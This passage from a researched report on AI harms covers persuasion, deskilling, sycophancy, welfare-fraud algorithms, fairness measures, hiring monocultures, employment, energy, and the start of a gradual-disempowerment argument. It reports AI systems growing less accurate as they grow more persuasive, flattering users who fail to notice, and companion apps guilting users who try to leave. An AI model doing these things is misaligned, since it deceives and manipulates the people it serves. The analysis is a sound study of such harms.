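| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on transcripts of successful conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A company that optimises for persuasion may therefore mislead people without meaning to, and will not notice unless it checks accuracy separately. However, the last row of the table shows that training can improve accuracy without making a model less persuasive.

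Participants were paid to take the survey and talked with the chatbot for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot, so the effect on voters outside the study may be much smaller. They also tested only politics. A shop that instructs its assistant to sell, or a charity that instructs one to raise money, might face the same trade-off. Either could test this with little effort by checking a sample of the assistant's claims with and without the instruction.

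### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

People have long handed mental work to tools, which psychologists call *cognitive offloading*. This frees attention for other things, but it becomes a problem when someone still needs to be able to do the work themselves, either because the tool is sometimes unavailable or because they have to check its output.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software that highlights possible growths during an examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations in which doctors worked without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The drop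 is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, although Bengio and colleagues call it a 6% drop.

If the doctors did get worse, the harm falls on patients examined without the software. But the before-and-after study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when the software was off.

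The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers could assign the tool at random. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with one of two tools based on GPT-4, or with no AI. One tool worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor version, with instructions written with teachers' help to give hints and withhold the answer. Students using the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and students using the tutor version solved 127% more. On a later exam taken without help, students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had used no AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the no-AI group.

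This probably happened because students asked for answers and copied them. A better model would not solve this, since more reliable answers are even more tempting to copy. The guardrails prevented most of the harm but did not improve exam results, even though practice results improved greatly. The experiment covered only a few sessions at one school, so it shows what can happen when students first get such a tool but not how they fare over years.

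Three randomised trials in 2026 tested products designed for teaching, with very different results:

- Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year's typical progress. Stronger students gained most.
- Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who used the practice site Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, much like those others have made without one. They seldom opened the tutor.
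- Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, worked with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course.

The trials' results don't contradict one another, because the trials differ in the students' age, the product and the measure of success. Google DeepMind was also testing its own product. The most plausible explanation for the different results is who controlled the tool. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, and instructions written with teachers' help limited the damage in Turkey. No trial directly compared teacher-led with independent use, so a school that wants to rely on this explanation should make that comparison with its own students. It should also test them without the tool, because both Turkish versions would have looked successful if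 judged by practice scores alone.

### Do users' choices settle the matter?

Adults chose most of these products and say they value them. De Freitas and colleagues found that reviews of the companion app Replika averaged 4.73 stars when they mentioned loneliness and 3.96 when they didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. An assessor needs a better reason than distaste to override such choices. People are entitled to comfort that doesn't improve them, and few would want a regulator to limit how much they play word games. Someone who is housebound or recently bereaved may also have no other person to text.

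Consent is a good answer to concerns about harm when an adult understands what the product is likely to do to them, can notice it happening, can stop easily, and is the only person harmed. Nobody has wronged a man who knows that his companion is software, enjoys its company, and has heard that it probably won't make him less lonely in the long run. The same is true of a professional who doesn't mind forgetting how to format a bibliography.

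These conditions often aren't met when a model flatters its users. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had talked to the agreeable model called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other participants did theirs. They believed they were getting the advice they had agreed to take. Similarly, the Turkish students who used the ordinary version did not think they had learned less. A general warning would help only a little, because someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister can't look up the right answer to check the model's verdict.

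Consent is also weaker evidence when the product has shaped the preference. The 500 people in the choice experiment decided after short conversations, when a warm manner is most appealing. In the British trial that appeal shrank by 62% over 20 sessions, while the wish for more companionship grew. Training on quick ratings also relies on early impressions. For the 23% who grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, continued use is weak evidence that they are glad to be using it. It is even weaker evidence when an app makes someone feel guilty for saying goodbye, because the user has just said they want to leave.

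A company that wants to rely on consent could collect better evidence of it. It could give volunteers the usual version for one month and a less flattering version for another, in random order. It could then tell them what it had measured about their mood, learning or social life, and ask which version they want to keep. If most still chose the flattering version, critics would have to respect that. The answer would cover only adults who could understand the results, and not, for example, a 14-year-old, whose agreement carries less weight in law and ethics.

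Users cannot consent on behalf of other people whom their use of AI may harm. If a chatbot's advice leads a user not to apologize to his sister, she is affected even though she never accepted the chatbot's terms of service. Similarly, a patient has not agreed to the risk that her doctor, after relying on AI, has become worse at spotting growths.

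## Harms to people about whom AI systems help decide

When a welfare office uses an AI system to score people for fraud, or the police use one to compare people on camera with a list of suspects, those people usually cannot ask for an alternative, as a patient who worries about her doctor's skill can ask to see another doctor. They did not choose the system, often do not know about it, and may have no way to see or challenge its results about them.

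The organisation that buys the system takes far less risk than the people the system judges. A fraud score saves staff time, and when the score is wrong, the person under investigation suffers most of the harm. The buyer is also more likely to hear about mistakes that lose it money. A welfare office that misses a fraud has a reason to find out why, but if it accuses an innocent person, it may learn of the mistake only when that person works out what went wrong and proves it. A system may therefore draw few complaints because it is accurate, or because the people it misjudges cannot challenge its decisions.

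Judges in the Netherlands, Australia and Britain have ruled on what governments owe the people they assess in this way, and accuracy played only a small part in their reasoning.

### SyRI: a secret score

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies such as a city council and the tax authority would ask the social affairs ministry to link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing records. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, and anyone whose total passed a cut-off became a potential hit. One sign was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. After analysts removed what they took to be false hits, the ministry issued a "risk report" on each remaining person, marking them as worth investigating.

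Civil society groups sued, and in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion and not requiring advance proof that SyRI worked.

The government lost because nobody outside it could check the system. The government called SyRI a simple decision tree, but the court could not confirm this because neither the model nor the warning signs had been disclosed. Officials also had no duty to tell people that their data had been processed or that a risk report had been filed about them. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against it.

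The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or a migration background. They did not find that it was inaccurate or that it discriminated, but without seeing the model they could not tell whether the safeguards were enough. Outsiders applying the four-step test for distinguishing technical failure from the harm of a working system could not have got past step two. Part of the answer to step three is still clear, because even a perfectly accurate SyRI would have combined innocent residents' records without telling them.

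The government said it kept the model secret because people who knew the warning signs could change their behaviour to avoid them. That concern is reasonable for a sign such as renting a lock-up garage, since a fraudster could rent one in someone else's name, but it doesn't explain why an independent body could not inspect the model in private. The ruling left room for such an inspection, since the judges did not object to risk profiles as such and said other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. The only group that advised on projects beforehand consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and the ministry could ignore its advice.

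### Robodebt: an unlawful rule, automated

SyRI selected people for investigation, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme could result in a bill. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared benefit recipients' fortnightly income reports with their tax records. The tax records covered longer periods, so the system spread the recorded income evenly across each period, a method called *income averaging*.

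Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports her income correctly. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system compares that average with the zero income she reported while unemployed and flags A$500 of apparently undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

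She then had to explain the difference, and if she did not, the government decided that she owed it money. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips several years old. The government took repayments from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement and declared that debts based on income averaging were invalid unless other evidence showed a steady income. The government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. The judge said ministers and senior officials should have realised that many recipients do casual or intermittent work, which makes an average a poor guide to what they earned in any fortnight.

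The Robodebt software did the averaging it was designed to do, and better arithmetic would have produced the same unlawful debts. But it failed at its broader purpose of recovering real overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging as the government used it was inaccurate as well as unlawful. Robodebt shows how an organisation can automate a bad rule without any fault in the code, but it isn't an example of an accurate system that treats people badly.

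| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings the government expected over five years from the package that included Robodebt | A$1.7 billion |
| Debts it unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | At least A$1.763 billion |
| Money it recovered from about 381,000 of them | About A$751 million |
| First settlement, 2021, on top of refunds | A$112 million |
| Second settlement, 2026, on top of the first | Up to A$548.5 million |

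SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion is probably money the government claimed but never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to roughly A$1.4 billion. These sums don't measure the distress, and some families told the court that a demand for money had led to a suicide.

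The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that a memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had read the memo. The inquiry found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared.

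People who appealed Robodebt decisions to a tribunal won numerous rulings against income averaging, but the government kept using it against everyone else. A right of appeal is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody has to change the rule when an appeal succeeds. According to the inquiry, the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before it ended.

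How much officials knew is still disputed. The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents, which led to a new claim that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. A different judge approved the second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) and thought the new claim strong, especially for the period after 2017. But the claim never went to trial, so no court has ruled on it.

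The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments automating decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Independent examination might have helped most, because anyone who understood casual work could have quickly spotted the flaw in income averaging.

### Facial recognition: fewer mistakes, more scanning

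On 23 February 2024 a police facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with the faces of people the police are looking for. A perfect system would have told the brothers apart, so that harm would disappear at step three of the test, but the system would still scan everyone else. Better accuracy may even lead to more scanning, because a more reliable camera is easier to justify in more places. If a police force cuts its rate of false matches from one in 1,000 faces to one in 10,000 but then scans ten times as many faces, it will wrongly match as many people as before.

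Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that London's Metropolitan Police adopted after the stop, in September 2024. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. According to William Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, this was the second major court challenge to live facial recognition in England and Wales.

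In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's challenge to the police's facial recognition policy, finding it clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. Under the policy, police may use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. They must assess each deployment beforehand, including its likely effect on lawful protest. If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system immediately deletes the biometric data. In an earlier case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had objected to the lack of clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist and where police could use the cameras.

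In its 2026 ruling, the court did not decide whether finding wanted people justifies scanning everyone who walks past, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They also did not bring a claim under the public sector equality duty. The judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool, and they refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and geographical reach. A police force can therefore cite the ruling as evidence that its rules are clear, but not that the scanning is worthwhile.

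### One tool, two standards of fairness

Even when an organisation publishes its rules and lets experts inspect its model, experts with the same data may disagree about whether the model treats groups fairly. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's data support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated medium or high risk did reoffend.

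Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an equation that holds for any tool that flags some people and not others:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
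- FNR is the *false negative rate*, the share of people who reoffend whom the tool did not flag.
- FPR is the *false positive rate*, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N, N × p people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the tool wrongly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing by N × (1 − p), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

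Now take two invented groups of 1,200 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Correctly flagged | 390 | 234 |
| Missed | 210 | 126 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| Flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 35% | 35% |
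| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged (FPR) | 43% | 19% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, the tool is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B.

Engineers can change a tool's positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend) and false negative rate (FNR, the share of reoffenders it misses) by retraining the model or moving the cut-off, but they can't change the groups' base rates of reoffending. To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 19% while keeping PPV at 60%, they would have to accept an FNR of 72% in group A, compared with 35% in group B. If they instead kept FNR at 35%, PPV would have to be 78% in group A, compared with 60% in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the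 base rates are equal or the tool never wrongly flags anyone.

The base rates may be misleading. Researchers can't observe every crime, so they rely on police and court records. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of its residents' offences enter the records and its base rate appears to rise. This is the same kind of mistake as using medical costs to measure health. Better records might narrow the gap between groups, but the conflict would remain unless the true base rates were equal.

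The equation doesn't determine which inequality is acceptable. A judge may care most about PPV, because a rating should mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, while a future victim has more reason to care about the false negative rate. Wrongly flagging someone is a grave harm if the flag keeps them in jail, but failing to flag someone may be worse if the flag leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment.

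Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which mistakes to tolerate and whom they may affect. This is an ethical decision even when an engineer makes it by accepting a software default. Amsterdam faced such a choice when it built a model to check welfare applications. An organisation should record which measure it chose, who took part in the decision, and how the system performs on the measures it rejected.

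### Would people decide better?

Defenders of these systems reply that human decisions are biased and opaque too. A judge may be harsher before lunch or towards people with a certain accent, and nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning the way they can inspect a formula. If a human would make worse decisions than an imperfect algorithm, refusing to use the algorithm also harms people.

The evidence on accuracy mostly favours fixed formulas over expert judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of a fixed formula or procedure, mainly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%.

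In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated releasing New York defendants according to an algorithm's predictions. They found that this could have cut the number jailed while awaiting trial by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Results in practice might differ, because the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and because judges may ignore a score or follow it only when it confirms what they already think.

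In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that people recruited online, most of whom had no expertise in criminal justice, could predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants about as accurately as COMPAS did. The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, so judges might not do as well. Still, the result shows that a buyer can't assume a particular product beats human judgement just because formulas often do.

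A critic who wants to reject an algorithm because of its errors, or because of a gap between groups, must therefore also show that the likely alternative is better. The housing association's tenants might be no better off if a tired clerk sorted their messages. Robodebt's defenders can't use this argument, because the law already required officials to look at actual fortnightly income instead.

Other objections apply however accurate the algorithm is. An unlawful debt is still unlawful when it is calculated correctly. A more accurate SyRI would have linked just as many records in secret, and a better camera still scans everyone who passes. Overall accuracy also doesn't settle which group should bear more of the mistakes.

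An algorithm can in principle be easier to check than a person, so the objection about opacity is only partly right. Researchers can run a formula on thousands of cases and compare the results, as they did with the health-cost algorithm, but nobody can do that with a caseworker. SyRI was harder to check because the government chose to keep it secret. But an algorithm can't listen to an explanation and change its mind as a caseworker can, so the person it scores needs access to an official with the time, information and authority to overrule it.

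A caseworker who misunderstands casual work harms the people in one caseload, and a colleague may decide differently, but Robodebt applied one misunderstanding to hundreds of thousands of people. Because every case used the same rule, the government could have stopped the harm everywhere by changing it as soon as the first tribunal rejected averaging.

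## Harms that appear only at the scale of a society

Everyone billed under Robodebt received a letter demanding money and could challenge it at a tribunal. Some harms give people no specific decision to challenge. For example, a country's graduates may find that hardly anyone is hiring beginners, although no employer has wronged them in a way a court would recognise.

### Why complaints miss it

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If the police use facial recognition that makes more mistakes with darker skin, a person they wrongly stop suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, in this case living in a country that treats its people equally, so it also affects people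 who never walk past a camera.

It is debatable whether a society has interests beyond those of its members. Either way, harms to society can go unchallenged, because European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI. Smuha gives three reasons why they may not. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove what caused it (the "knowledge gap problem"). Each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a case (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have accepted the practice in return for some benefit (the "egocentrism problem"). For example, a voter who lets a quiz app profile her has given up her own complaint, but the election also affects people who never used the app.

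The harm may also emerge years later, and so many people may have contributed to it that nobody feels responsible. Civil society groups overcame some of these obstacles when they sued over SyRI, but often only the person whose right is at stake can bring a claim.

*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds the same gap in EU regulation. Authorities act mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, but ranking, recommending and nudging are often lawful and change behaviour gradually across a whole population.

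### Four mechanisms

Small effects can add up to serious harm across a society. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If one in 100,000 of them came to serious harm, that would be 7,000 people, but a company with 50,000 users would probably see no cases. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) compares this to lead in food, which can damage a population's mental health even though nobody could detect it in a single meal.

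Harms can also affect those who did nothing to cause them. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves money now. If most employers do the same, the whole industry may run short of experienced staff in ten years, even the firms that kept training people.

Many organisations may rely on one model, or on several that make the same mistakes, so their errors fall on the same people. Algorithms that differ can still cause harm by reacting to one another. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

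The fourth mechanism is a loss of bargaining power. Employers make concessions partly because they need workers, and governments do so partly because they need people to pay taxes and staff public offices. If AI can do the work instead, people have less to bargain with, even if they keep all their legal rights.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five use one model that gives her the same answer every time, the chance is 30%. The average number of wrong rejections is 1.5 in both cases, so an auditor who checked each employer's error rate separately would see no difference.

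Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and the five employers with a shared model would score about 123. In tests on credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Building on a shared general-purpose model gave mixed results. In tests on photographs, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped most, the opposite of what the team expected.

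Sharing a hiring algorithm can hurt employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. If both rank for themselves and disagree about who is best, the second firm still gets its own first choice, who under the model's assumptions is better on average than a second choice. The algorithm's extra accuracy may not make up for the loss of an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people without it. An almost perfect algorithm would avoid this problem, since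 firms that all used the correct ranking would hire the best candidates.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from real applicants. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games, covering 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended against 10% for all four. As a rough guide, if its decisions were independent, its average rejection rate of 41.8% would lead to about 3% being rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, which is also more than expected by chance.

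For comparison, the team reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the overlap comes from using one vendor rather than from hiring in general, though the two datasets differ in jobs, countries and stage of hiring.

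The pymetrics records don't show who was qualified, so some of the 4% may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs. But few people were unsuitable for everything. When the company ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful got 52 recommendations. If people had applied somewhat more widely than they did, they would have needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

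Overall rates can also hide harm. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which passes the American four-fifths test. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants.

Large language models may increase the overlap. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different companies by having them choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Before the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, all ten rejected the same candidate 5.6% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the candidate's race, sex and age. Some of this agreement is welcome, because the training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs. But it made eight of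 the ten less likely to pick older candidates.

Buying from a different company is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

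### If the number of jobs is fixed

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026; Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of employers sharing a hiring algorithm. If five employers all reject a qualified applicant, they presumably hire five other people. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work however the firms choose, though a shared algorithm changes which ten. It might exclude a whole social group if it is extremely biased against that group, but separate algorithms can leave a group jobless too, even if none of them ranks it last. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect and correct.

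In the model in Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), a shared algorithm also benefits applicants because more of them get their first choice of employer, although employers tend to end up with applicants they like less.

The argument is a stronger answer to the claim that shared models raise unemployment than to the complaint that they concentrate it on the same people. If employers rank people differently, the ten who miss out this year may find work next year. A stable shared algorithm is more likely to reject the same ten again, and one long spell without work can do more damage than several short ones spread among more people. The assumption of a fixed total also fits hiring better than lending, because the number of loans can vary. Banks that use one model and one cut-off could therefore shut out more people in total, which is the situation the 30% figure applies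 to.

### Jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

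Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

The same paper reports no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The Budget Lab at Yale also found the mix of occupations broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as summarised in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

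Whether young people have been hurt is more contested. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu examined American survey data for June to August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with previous summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

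A paper from the US Census Bureau the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors. That may help reconcile the results, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but doesn't count as unemployed. The survey is also small for such a narrow group, so it could miss a moderate effect.

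The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. They also found that fewer contracts ended, and that total employment at firms that use AI intensively was about the same as at other firms.

None of this proves that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and say that part of the gap opened before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms. A reasonable reading is that beginners are finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations and that AI is probably part of the reason, though how much it contributes is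 unknown.

### Sameness, information and market power

A tool can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another than the stories written without them. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, and someone who reads only one story would not notice the similarity.

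Later work points to training as one source of the sameness. Bone and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback made language models' output much more uniform in tasks such as storytelling. A model that people like better may therefore also produce more uniform output. An experiment with one model and one kind of story can't show how much a whole literature has narrowed, since writers may use different tools and edit the output.

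Sameness is more serious when people are looking for the truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some models had probably seen some of the answers in training, which may distort the figures. Still, a journalist who checks one chatbot's forecast against another's may take a shared mistake for confirmation.

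There is less evidence about effects on public debate as a whole. The experiments on persuasion measured individual opinions, but an election also depends on what the other side does and what people hear elsewhere. An assessor therefore shouldn't estimate the effect on an election by multiplying the experimental results by the number of voters.

Concentration is easier to see, at least in particular markets. By May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60 of America's 100 largest companies and eight of its ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one hiring vendor, HireVue. Buyers that depend on one supplier can't easily refuse a price rise or a change to the model. Kommerskollegium argues that AI also shifts competition from price and quality towards control of attention, because platforms decide which sellers people see. It also argues that Europe risks becoming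 dependent on AI companies elsewhere. Both consequences are plausible, but the agency presents them as analysis rather than measured losses.

### Electricity

Electricity use is the easiest of these effects to add up. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase.

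The projection may be too high, because planned projects in places such as Texas and Finland far exceed what local grids can supply and some will never open. The harm also depends on where the power comes from and who else needs it, so a global total is a poor guide to whether one town's grid is under strain.

Bengio and colleagues covered environmental effects in their 2025 report but left them out in 2026, when they narrowed their scope to risks from the most advanced AI. An organisation that takes its list of harms from the 2026 report will have to add environmental effects itself.

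### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The largest claim about bargaining power comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People steer economies, governments and cultures deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
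2. These institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, competition pushes firms and states to use it in place of people.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases carry less weight.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.
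6. Eventually people can no longer regain their influence, although each step seemed reasonable to whoever took it.

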